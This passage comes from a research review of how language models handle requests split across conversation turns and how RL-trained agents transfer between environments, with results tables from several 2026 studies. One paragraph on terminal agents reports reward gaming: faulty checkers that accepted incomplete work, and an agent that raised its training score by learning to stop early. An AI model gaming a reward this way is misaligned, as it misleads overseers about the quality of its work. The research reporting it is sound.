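where ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if the constraint allows x and 0 if it rules x out. Loci deletes constraints with a high cᵢ, checks doubtful ones with the user and keeps the rest. In free-form conversations, it reduced the number of extra turns needed after a first failure by 46% to 79%, compared with the best alternative tested. This improvement required no change to the model's weights, only to its record of the conversation.

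### A complete request after earlier turns

The split requests make a model combine details from several messages. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, test whether earlier turns affect a reply even when the last request makes sense without them. They put up to seven related questions and answers before each request from AlpacaEval, a set of single-turn chat prompts. GPT-4 wrote the earlier answers for every model, so that a model's own mistakes in those turns would not affect its last reply.

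In the main comparison, called Self, a judge model chose between a model's reply after the earlier turns and the same model's reply to the request alone. A win rate of 50% means no gap between the two. Because both replies come from the same model and answer the same request, differences in knowledge and task difficulty largely cancel out. A second comparison, called Absolute, compared the reply after the earlier turns with GPT-4's reply to the request alone.

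| Model | AlpacaEval, single turn | Absolute | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |

GPT-5 Chat and the small Llama model differ greatly in general quality, yet both scored 40.2 against themselves. In all three open families, the larger model had the lower Self score. General ability evidently does not ensure that a model answers equally well later in a conversation.

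The two comparisons sometimes disagree. After earlier turns, Llama 3.1 8B's replies usually lost to its own single-turn replies, yet they did slightly better against GPT-4 than the single-turn replies did. One possible reason is that the Absolute score corrects for reply length, while the Self score only counts wins. If a model writes less later in a conversation and the judge prefers longer replies, some of the Self gap would come from shorter replies, which a user might not mind.

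### Adding conversations to the training data

Graf and colleagues point out that open training recipes use mainly single-turn data. To test the effect of adding conversations, they took prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related questions to go before each one. They either fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B further on 10,000 of these conversations or added preference pairs made from them to its usual preference training.

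| Training | Self | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original | 30.1 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT, 10,000 conversations added | 42.9 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference training, original | 35.0 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference training, 10,000 added | 41.2 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| Preference training, 20,000 added | 44.2 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

(The set of 20,000 also included conversations in which a model played both sides.)

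SFT closed almost two thirds of the gap to 50. Single-turn chat quality barely changed, so the improvement was mostly specific to multi-turn conversation. But SFT also lowered scores by about five points on both IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preference training largely avoided these drops. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more on the quality of the models that wrote the responses.

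The training and test conversations were built in similar ways, by placing related questions before a complete request. The gain is therefore close to a held-in result and may not carry over to requests spread over several turns.

### A model as its own teacher

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to handle split requests without learning any answers from a stronger model. They measured success with two ratios:

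recovery rate = (P_after − P_before) / (P_single − P_before)

attainment = P_after / P_single

P_single is the original model's score with all the shards in one message. P_before and P_after are its scores over several turns, before and after training. Suppose a model scores 90 with a single message and 60 over several turns, and training raises the second score to 84. The model has recovered 24 of the 30 lost points, which is a recovery rate of 0.80. Its attainment is 84/90, or about 0.93. Attainment is high even for a model that had little to recover, and this model would have an attainment of 0.67 without any training.

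The training has two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, then solves the problem once it has everything. The final answers are the model's own correct solutions to the single-message version.
2. In *self-distillation*, an unchanged copy of the model gets all the shards in one message and writes an answer. The copy in training goes through the conversation turn by turn, writing its own intermediate replies. Training then moves its probabilities for the tokens of the final answer towards those of the unchanged copy.

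If p is the unchanged copy's distribution over the next token and q is the trained copy's, the loss in the second stage is the average over the answer's tokens of

JS(p ‖ q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = (p + q)/2

Unlike a reward for the whole conversation, this gives a signal at every token.

The researchers trained on split versions of GSM8K problems and tested on other problems from the same benchmark.

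| Model | Single message, before | Several turns, before | Several turns, after | Recovery rate | Attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% | 93% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% | 92% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's multi-turn score to only 55.6. Self-distillation raised it to 60.0 with ready-made intermediate replies and to 71.7 with the model's own replies. As in the comparisons of demonstrations and rewards, training worked better on text the model had produced itself.

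The models learned only from solutions they could already write, so the training could hardly have added mathematical ability. It must have elicited existing ability in a new setting. The aptitude results of Laban and colleagues fit this explanation, since untrained models already solved many split requests in some runs.

The argument is weaker for the habit of waiting. GPT-4o split the training problems and GPT-4o-mini wrote the deferrals and requests for missing details, so demonstrations from other models taught the trained models how to behave before they had all the facts. The original models may also have waited occasionally, as some did in the experiments of Laban and colleagues, but finding out how often would require sampling them repeatedly. Learning the new behaviour also lowered the 3-billion-weight model's score on single-message problems by 7.6 points, while the larger models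 lost at most 4.4.

The habit seems to transfer to other tasks. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models trained on mathematics on a few dozen to about 200 final answers from two other tasks, without training them further on the intermediate turns. Llama 3.1 8B's score on database queries then rose from 31.4 to 62.0, close to its single-message score of 65.4. Phi-4's score on calls to software tools rose from 29.9 to 89.0, well above its single-message score of 67.3. Training had also taught Phi-4 the strict output format, so not all of its gain came from handling conversation better.

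The simulated user in these tests always gave the missing details eventually, so waiting was a good strategy. In a small additional test, the user gave false values and later corrected them. The trained Llama model did about as well there as with an ordinary user.

### Asking questions and using the answers

A model that needs a detail can also ask for it. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Shaikh and colleagues of conversation logs, in which people were 15 times as likely as language models to ask follow-up questions. But asking too often is a fault, so a test has to include cases in which the model should stop asking questions.

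*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short dialogues that start with an ambiguous request, such as one for information about "the seal". After a clarifying question, the simulated user replies in one of six ways. The model should answer if the reply is precise or the user refuses to clarify, and ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The table shows how often four of the ten models made the right choice after three kinds of reply.

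| Model | Precise | Vague | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |

Some models seem to lean towards asking questions and others towards answering, whatever the user has said. Luo and colleagues conclude that models generally answer too early. That is true of Qwen2.5 7B, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question in 63% of the cases where the user had just given a precise reply.

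The paper also reports that accuracy falls sharply from the first turn to the second. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. For Qwen2.5 7B, the second-turn accuracy of 50.6% equals its first-turn accuracy of 87.4% multiplied by its average of 57.9% over the six kinds of reply. The figures for other models follow the same pattern, which would be expected if a dialogue counted as correct only when both choices were right.

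Luo and colleagues then built a system that calls the same model in several steps to list the missing details, guess which of the six kinds of user it is dealing with, and decide whether to ask. The average for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 57.9% to 88.0% with no change to the weights, which suggests that the model could already make much better choices than it usually did. However, the system had an advantage because it used the same list of user types that the researchers had used to write the test.

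A clarifying question is useful only if the model can then use the answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, measured asking and answering separately on questions about financial reports. Before training, a Llama model and a Qwen model almost never asked for clarification when they should have. After supervised fine-tuning, they chose correctly on 68% and 71% of ambiguous turns. But when they chose correctly, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time.

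Su and Healey attribute the remaining errors mainly to the models failing to use the user's answer. Their test doesn't fully isolate that failure, because a model can be right to ask a question but ask the wrong one, and the simulated user then just calls it irrelevant. The models may also have been unable to do the financial arithmetic. Giving them the user's question and the missing detail in one message, as Laban and colleagues did with their bulleted lists, would show how much of the failure comes from the conversation.

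### A separate ability or missing practice

Graf and colleagues conclude that conversation is a distinct dimension of ability, which single-turn tests do not capture. This is well supported as a claim about measurement, since the Self scores did not follow single-turn quality.

A model could do badly in conversation for lack of practice if nearly all its training examples have one turn, so the failure doesn't show that conversation depends on a separate mechanism in the model. The effect of 10,000 added conversations supports this explanation, and so does the recovery that Chen and colleagues achieved with the models' own solutions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise argue that the failure lies in the interaction between user and model, not in the model's capability.

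An ordinary single-turn fine-tuning example shows a request followed at once by a complete response, so thousands of them could teach a model that every message calls for a full solution. Chen and colleagues blame standard post-training for reinforcing premature answers, because it optimises the next reply and not the whole conversation. The experiments cannot test this directly, since they all start from instruction-tuned models. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same requests, split over several turns, would help to show whether post-training causes premature answers.

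Lack of practice is a less certain explanation for the leading closed models. Their developers do not publish the training data, but these models presumably learn from many real conversations, and the newer ones still scored about a third lower when requests were split over several turns.

Conversation is also probably not a single ability. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, describe a benchmark that divides it into four: keeping to earlier instructions, using details the user mentioned before, staying consistent, and editing successive versions of a text. Waiting for missing details and answering a complete request after unrelated turns may also be separate abilities. Training a model on the conversations of Graf and colleagues and testing it on split requests, or the reverse, would show whether practice at one helps with the other.

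## Acting in unfamiliar environments

An *agent* is a language model that acts on software or a simulated world and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. An early mistake can spoil later steps, as in a conversation over several turns, but an agent's actions can also change its environment. Developers often train an agent with rewards in one environment and hope it will do well in others. Experimental results on how well this works vary widely, partly because researchers define a new environment differently.

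### The agent loop

ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks. In *EnvHarness* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues use one of its tasks, "put a clean mug on the desk", to show how developers can modify an environment. In one modified version, the mug starts in a closed drawer. An episode of that version might go like this:

| Action | Observation |
|---|---|
| go to drawer 1 | The drawer is closed. |
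| open drawer 1 | There is a mug inside. |
| take mug 1 from drawer 1 | You are holding the mug. |
| clean mug 1 with sink 1 | Nothing happens. |
| go to sink 1 | You are at the sink. |
| clean mug 1 with sink 1 | The mug is clean. |
| go to desk 1 | You are at the desk. |
| put mug 1 on desk 1 | The mug is on the desk. |

A program then checks the simulated house and gives a reward of 1 if a clean mug is on the desk, and 0 otherwise. The agent's fourth action failed because the agent was not at the sink. ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens", after every invalid action, so the agent had to work out the reason itself.

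Reinforcement learning (RL) assigns one advantage to the whole episode, so every action in a successful episode gets the same credit, including a failed attempt to clean a mug. Training can separate useful actions from useless ones only over many episodes.

An agent that practises ALFWorld tasks might learn to look for an object before planning what to do with it, which would help in many environments. It might also learn the exact wording of ALFWorld's commands, which would be useful only in ALFWorld. Both would raise its ALFWorld score, so researchers can distinguish them only by testing the agent in another environment.

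### One environment for training, five for testing

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), Xi, Guo and colleagues from Fudan University, Meituan and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory ran this test with five environments. The agent searches for and buys a product in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, makes items from the game Minecraft in TextCraft, does household tasks in ALFWorld, and moves through a grid of rooms in BabyAI.

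The researchers trained copies of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, each copy in a single environment, using the GRPO algorithm with eight attempts per task. They then tested every copy in all five environments. The table gives the 7-billion-weight model's average scores, out of 100.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
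| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

For one model, training in an environment raised its score there by 41.5 points on average, but its scores in the other four by only 3.4. For the other model, which has 3 billion weights, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3. Training in a different environment therefore gave about 7% to 8% of the gain from training in the same one. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 12 fell.

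The worst fall was in the 7-billion-weight model trained on BabyAI, whose WebShop score dropped from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at each step, and could no longer choose valid actions in WebShop, which provides no such list. That may be part of the reason, but a habit learned from BabyAI's interface should have harmed the smaller model too, and the same training raised that model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

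Training on SearchQA had the opposite effect on WebShop, raising the larger model's score by 18.5 points and the smaller one's by 7.7. In a sample episode, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and chose the right product. Training on WebShop raised SearchQA scores by only about 2 points in either model.

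Some environments were also harder to transfer to than others. For the larger model, training in other environments raised the BabyAI score by 10.6 points on average but lowered the ALFWorld score by 1.4. Xi and colleagues suggest that strict checking of actions and sparse feedback make ALFWorld and SearchQA difficult. However, they list the same properties for TextCraft as for ALFWorld, and agents transferred to TextCraft fairly well.

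### New tasks under the same rules

Transfer was much stronger from easy to hard tasks within a single environment. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks by how often the original 7-billion-weight model solved them, then trained some copies only on the easy ones. The table gives the 7-billion-weight model's scores on the hard tasks.

| Environment | Before training | After easy tasks | After hard tasks |
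|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

On average, training on easy tasks gave 88% of the improvement from training on hard tasks. The agent could use the same commands and knowledge of the environment for both kinds of task, so this result could occur without a general skill at acting.

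Training on easy tasks and then hard ones helped further in some environments. Xi and colleagues write that this order was best in most cases, although it gave the highest overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment. Practice also let the agents act in fewer steps. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, for example, the smaller model needed 4.2 steps per episode instead of 10.8.

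*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules that determine which actions are possible, what they change, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Under this definition, a developer can collect more attempts at the same tasks, write more tasks under the same rules, or build environments with different rules. The paper argues that only the last of these prepares an agent for environments whose rules it has not encountered.

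They also propose a way to measure how different two environments E and E′ are:

d(E, E′) = sup_π D( P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E), P(z₁, …, z_H | π, E′) )

Each z is one step's observation, action and feedback, H is the number of steps, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. "Sup" selects the way of acting, π, for which this difference is largest. If d is zero, the agent cannot tell the environments apart, even if their code differs. Renaming a command and removing gravity would both make d positive, so the measure does not predict which change an agent will find harder.

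### Training in several environments

Making training more varied by adding a second environment barely improved agents' average scores in unfamiliar environments. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. In the three environments absent from training, the agents scored on average 3.8 points above the untrained model, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment.

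The averages don't show how widely results varied between pairs. Training on ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 53.0, higher than after training on either alone. Training on SearchQA and then BabyAI gave a TextCraft score of 25.0, while the reverse order gave 40.6. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a better starting point than SearchQA's strict rules.

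They conclude that sequential training preserves earlier skills, which is mostly right, since scores in the first environment fell by only about 2 points on average. The exception is TextCraft, whose score fell after every second environment and dropped from 80.9 to 71.6 after SearchQA. Their claim that sequential training also matches or exceeds direct training in the second environment is too generous, because the agents beat direct training in only 5 of the 20 pairs and scored about 2 points lower on average. Earlier practice as an agent thus gave no lasting advantage in learning a new environment, though it might have made learning faster.

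Training in all five environments one after another gave results comparable to training on a random mixture of them. Either method is useful to a developer who knows where the agent will work, but the results don't measure transfer because no unfamiliar environment was left for testing.

The kind of practice may matter as well as the number of environments. *State2State* (2026) tested transfer from ScienceWorld to ALFWorld. RL on human-written ScienceWorld tasks transferred little, but the same number of training steps transferred better when the goals were taken from states found by exploring the environment. Random exploration produced better goals than exploration by a strong language model, perhaps because it reached deeper and more varied states.

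### From office work to software

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, reports wider transfer with a much larger model. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights, about 10 billion of them active at a time, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. Successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

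The model rarely got far enough in a task to earn a pass-or-fail reward, so it first learned from 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. In the RL stage that followed, its reward was the share of the task's criteria it met. The table shows success rates with one attempt per task.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
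| BFCL-V4, calls to software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The office test had only 40 tasks, so the first row shows a rise from 4 successes to 11. The SWE-Bench Pro result is based on 731 tasks. The trained model solved 77 that the original had failed, and the overall rates imply that it failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance, but Ritchie and colleagues made only one training run, so they cannot say whether another would give the same gain.

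Training on office tasks is very unlikely to have taught the model to program. A Qwen3.5 model of the same size scores 72.0 on SWE-bench Verified, another software benchmark, according to public figures collected by Chang and colleagues. Ritchie and colleagues think the training made the model more reliable at applying knowledge it already had. If they are right, the training elicited existing skills, but the study reports only pass@1, which is not enough to confirm this.

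The study also doesn't separate the effects of demonstrations and rewards. The model could have picked up working habits from Kimi K2.6 before RL. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the office tasks with an equal amount of software training, or find out which features of the tasks mattered. General changes in persistence, instruction following or tool use might account for part of the gain.

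### Synthetic tools and live search

The Rufus-Air recipe of Chang and colleagues included three stages of RL for agents. In the general stage, the model practised about 2,000 tasks from a collection of 1,000 synthetic environments. Each environment had its own database and about 35 tools, such as one for creating a playlist in a music service. A program checked the database at the end of each task and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The coding stage used a command line, and the search stage used the web.

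| Stage | Test | Before the stage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| General | Tau2-Retail | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| Search | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Search | Seal-0 | 48.6 | 54.0 |
| Search | HLE-Verified | 47.7 | 51.1 |

The general stage did not train on either of its two tests, so its result is better evidence of transfer than the comparison of finished models. But the model's earlier fine-tuning had included 3.6 million examples of general tool use, as well as the Tau2 dataset, and training in the synthetic environments may have built on that practice. Chang and colleagues read the result as evidence of a useful general skill at using tools, but the recipe includes no comparison between training in one environment and training in a thousand, so the result does not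 show that variety caused the gain.

In the search stage, the model trained with an inexpensive internal search engine and was tested with a search service it had never used. Its scores still rose by 3 to 5 points. This suggests it had learned more than the quirks of one search engine, though in both training and testing it answered questions by searching.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Decision*, a survey of how models learn to look for information, warn that effective queries may depend on the search system. They separate six abilities: deciding whether to search, wording a query, exploring sources, judging evidence, combining it, and choosing what to do next. A model could easily learn wording habits that fit only one system, since a keyword index and a system that matches meanings may need different queries. A correct final answer does not show which of the six abilities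 improved. The survey lists unfamiliar search environments as an open problem.

### Skills and their combination at the command line

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University investigated what RL changes in an agent that uses a computer's command line. They distinguish skills, such as writing a correct search command, from behaviours that span several steps, such as checking a result before finishing. They propose that pretraining and SFT provide the skills, while RL mainly changes how the agent selects and combines them. This idea extends Yuan and colleagues' work on nested string functions to longer tasks.

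The main model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 5.7 points on four command-line benchmarks at the start, 12.5 after SFT on 78,000 recorded attempts, and 19.4 after RL. To see what changed during RL, the researchers had GPT-5.4 mark which of 60 skills appeared in each attempt at 589 tasks, before and after that stage.

Skills that were rare before RL mostly remained rare. Which skills tended to appear together also changed little, with a correlation of 0.83 between the patterns before and after RL, where 1 means the same pattern. Which tasks used similar sets of skills changed much more, with a correlation of 0.27. The model seemed to be using much the same skills but on different tasks.

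Some of that second change may be ordinary variation in how an agent solves the same task from one attempt to the next. Comparing two sets of attempts by the same checkpoint would show how large this variation is. A fixed list of 60 skills also can't capture new skills that aren't on it.

Yao and colleagues also tried to predict which attempts succeeded. Given one success and one failure, a classifier that used behaviours picked the success 74% of the time after RL, while one that used the presence of skills was right about 55% of the time, close to guessing. However, marking a skill as present does not record whether the agent used it well, so an agent that writes a wrong command could get the same mark as one that writes the right command.

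To test transfer directly, the team sorted its training tasks into eight domains and trained on all eight or fewer. The table gives success rates on about 300 new tasks.

| RL training | All new tasks | Data tasks | Security tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 32.3% | 29.2% | 21.9% |
| Debugging and systems only | 49.2% | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| Four domains | 53.6% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| All eight domains | 53.9% | 56.9% | 40.6% |

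The agent trained on two domains improved in the other six by an average of about four fifths as much as an agent trained on all eight. This is far more transfer than Xi and colleagues found between their environments, but the agent used the same command line throughout. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, only the subjects changed, not the rules. The result is therefore more like transfer from easy to hard tasks than transfer from BabyAI to WebShop.

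Training in more environments did not always help. Yao and colleagues found at least one fault in over 60% of the environments in an existing collection, such as a checker that accepted incomplete work. Training on a filtered subset, with fewer than 30% of the environments, gave larger gains on two benchmarks than training on all of them. When an agent trained on another collection with a reward for partial success, its training score rose but its scores elsewhere fell, mainly because it had learned to stop early. Fine-tuning on a wider range of skills before RL prevented this.

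### General habits and local rules

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the office tasks strengthened habits that any long task requires, including gathering information, keeping a goal in mind and checking work. Some of the evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where the trained model ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, compared with 38% before training. Repeated material also fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what the model read, although it made about as many requests for information as before.

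Gathering information is the habit with the best evidence of transfer, because agents also carried it from SearchQA to WebShop and from one search engine to another. But agents do not learn it in every environment. When Xi and colleagues moved an agent trained on ALFWorld to SearchQA, it kept repeating nearly the same query.

Checking work is a more doubtful explanation. Yao and colleagues found that successful attempts more often included a check before finishing, so they gave an agent an extra reward for checking. The agent checked more often but solved no more tasks, whereas a penalty for repeating actions did improve its scores. The office-trained model's more frequent testing may therefore accompany better work without causing it. Xi and colleagues found that trained agents often stopped without verifying an answer, in both familiar and unfamiliar environments.

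The evidence on whether models keep a goal in mind comes mostly from selected examples. Ritchie and colleagues had no suitable measure of this across all tasks, and they chose examples in which the original model failed and the trained one succeeded. In one office task, every course in a study plan had to be at second-year level. The original model noted that a statistics course broke this rule, but added it anyway while repairing an overloaded semester. The trained model followed the rule. Xi and colleagues' results were less encouraging. Among agents trained outside WebShop, 21.9% of failures in WebShop involved losing track of earlier steps or results, compared with 4.3% among agents trained in it.

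Command formats and local rules are less likely to carry over. An agent has no reason to expect that "go to sink 1" will work in a web shop, and a rule such as cleaning a mug only at the sink applies only in the environment that sets it. Learning these details can still account for much of an agent's improvement within one environment. An agent can also cope with new commands if the prompt explains them. RL improved performance in the street-view navigation task even after Chu and colleagues replaced compass directions with "left" and "right". Adapting is harder when the agent has to discover new rules from feedback such as "Nothing happens".

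### A fair comparison with general capacities

The small gains between environments in the study by Xi and colleagues do not necessarily show that interaction skills generalise worse than general capacities such as mathematical reasoning, because switching environments can change more of the task. Ren and colleagues found that training on a number game helped a Qwen model with science questions, but in both tasks the model read one prompt and wrote one answer. Moving from BabyAI to WebShop changes the actions, observations, feedback and required knowledge all at once.

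Pretraining also favours some subjects. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of environments for RL, reports strong transfer in mathematics, code and science, and attributes this to how heavily those subjects feature in pretraining text. It reports little cross-domain benefit for abstract logic, which is rarer in that text. Logic puzzles need no interaction, so weak transfer is not limited to agents. The command line has a similar advantage over an invented grid world, because programmers have published a lot of text about it.

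The studies also differ in model size. Xi and colleagues used models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, while Rufus-Air and the office-trained model each have more than 100 billion. Xi and colleagues' two models gained almost the same amount in unfamiliar environments, but their sizes are too close to predict what a model fifteen times larger would do. The larger models also came from newer families and had practised with more kinds of tools, so their wider transfer cannot be credited to size alone.

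A fair comparison would train separate copies of one model on a general capacity and on an interactive task until both had improved by similar amounts. It would then change one feature at a time. An experimenter could measure the effect of the interface by renaming the commands or shortening the observations while keeping the goal and the final check the same. EnvHarness, the software layer built by Huang and colleagues, can make such changes around an existing environment without altering its checker. The experimenter could measure the effect of subject matter by keeping the interface and changing the tasks, as Yao and colleagues did.

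The test would also need a version without interaction, like the single-message requests in the conversation experiments. For the mug task, the prompt could describe the whole house and its rules, then ask for a complete list of actions. Researchers should also compare any gains with the gains from training directly on the same test, since a three-point gain is more impressive if direct training adds ten points than if it adds sixty.
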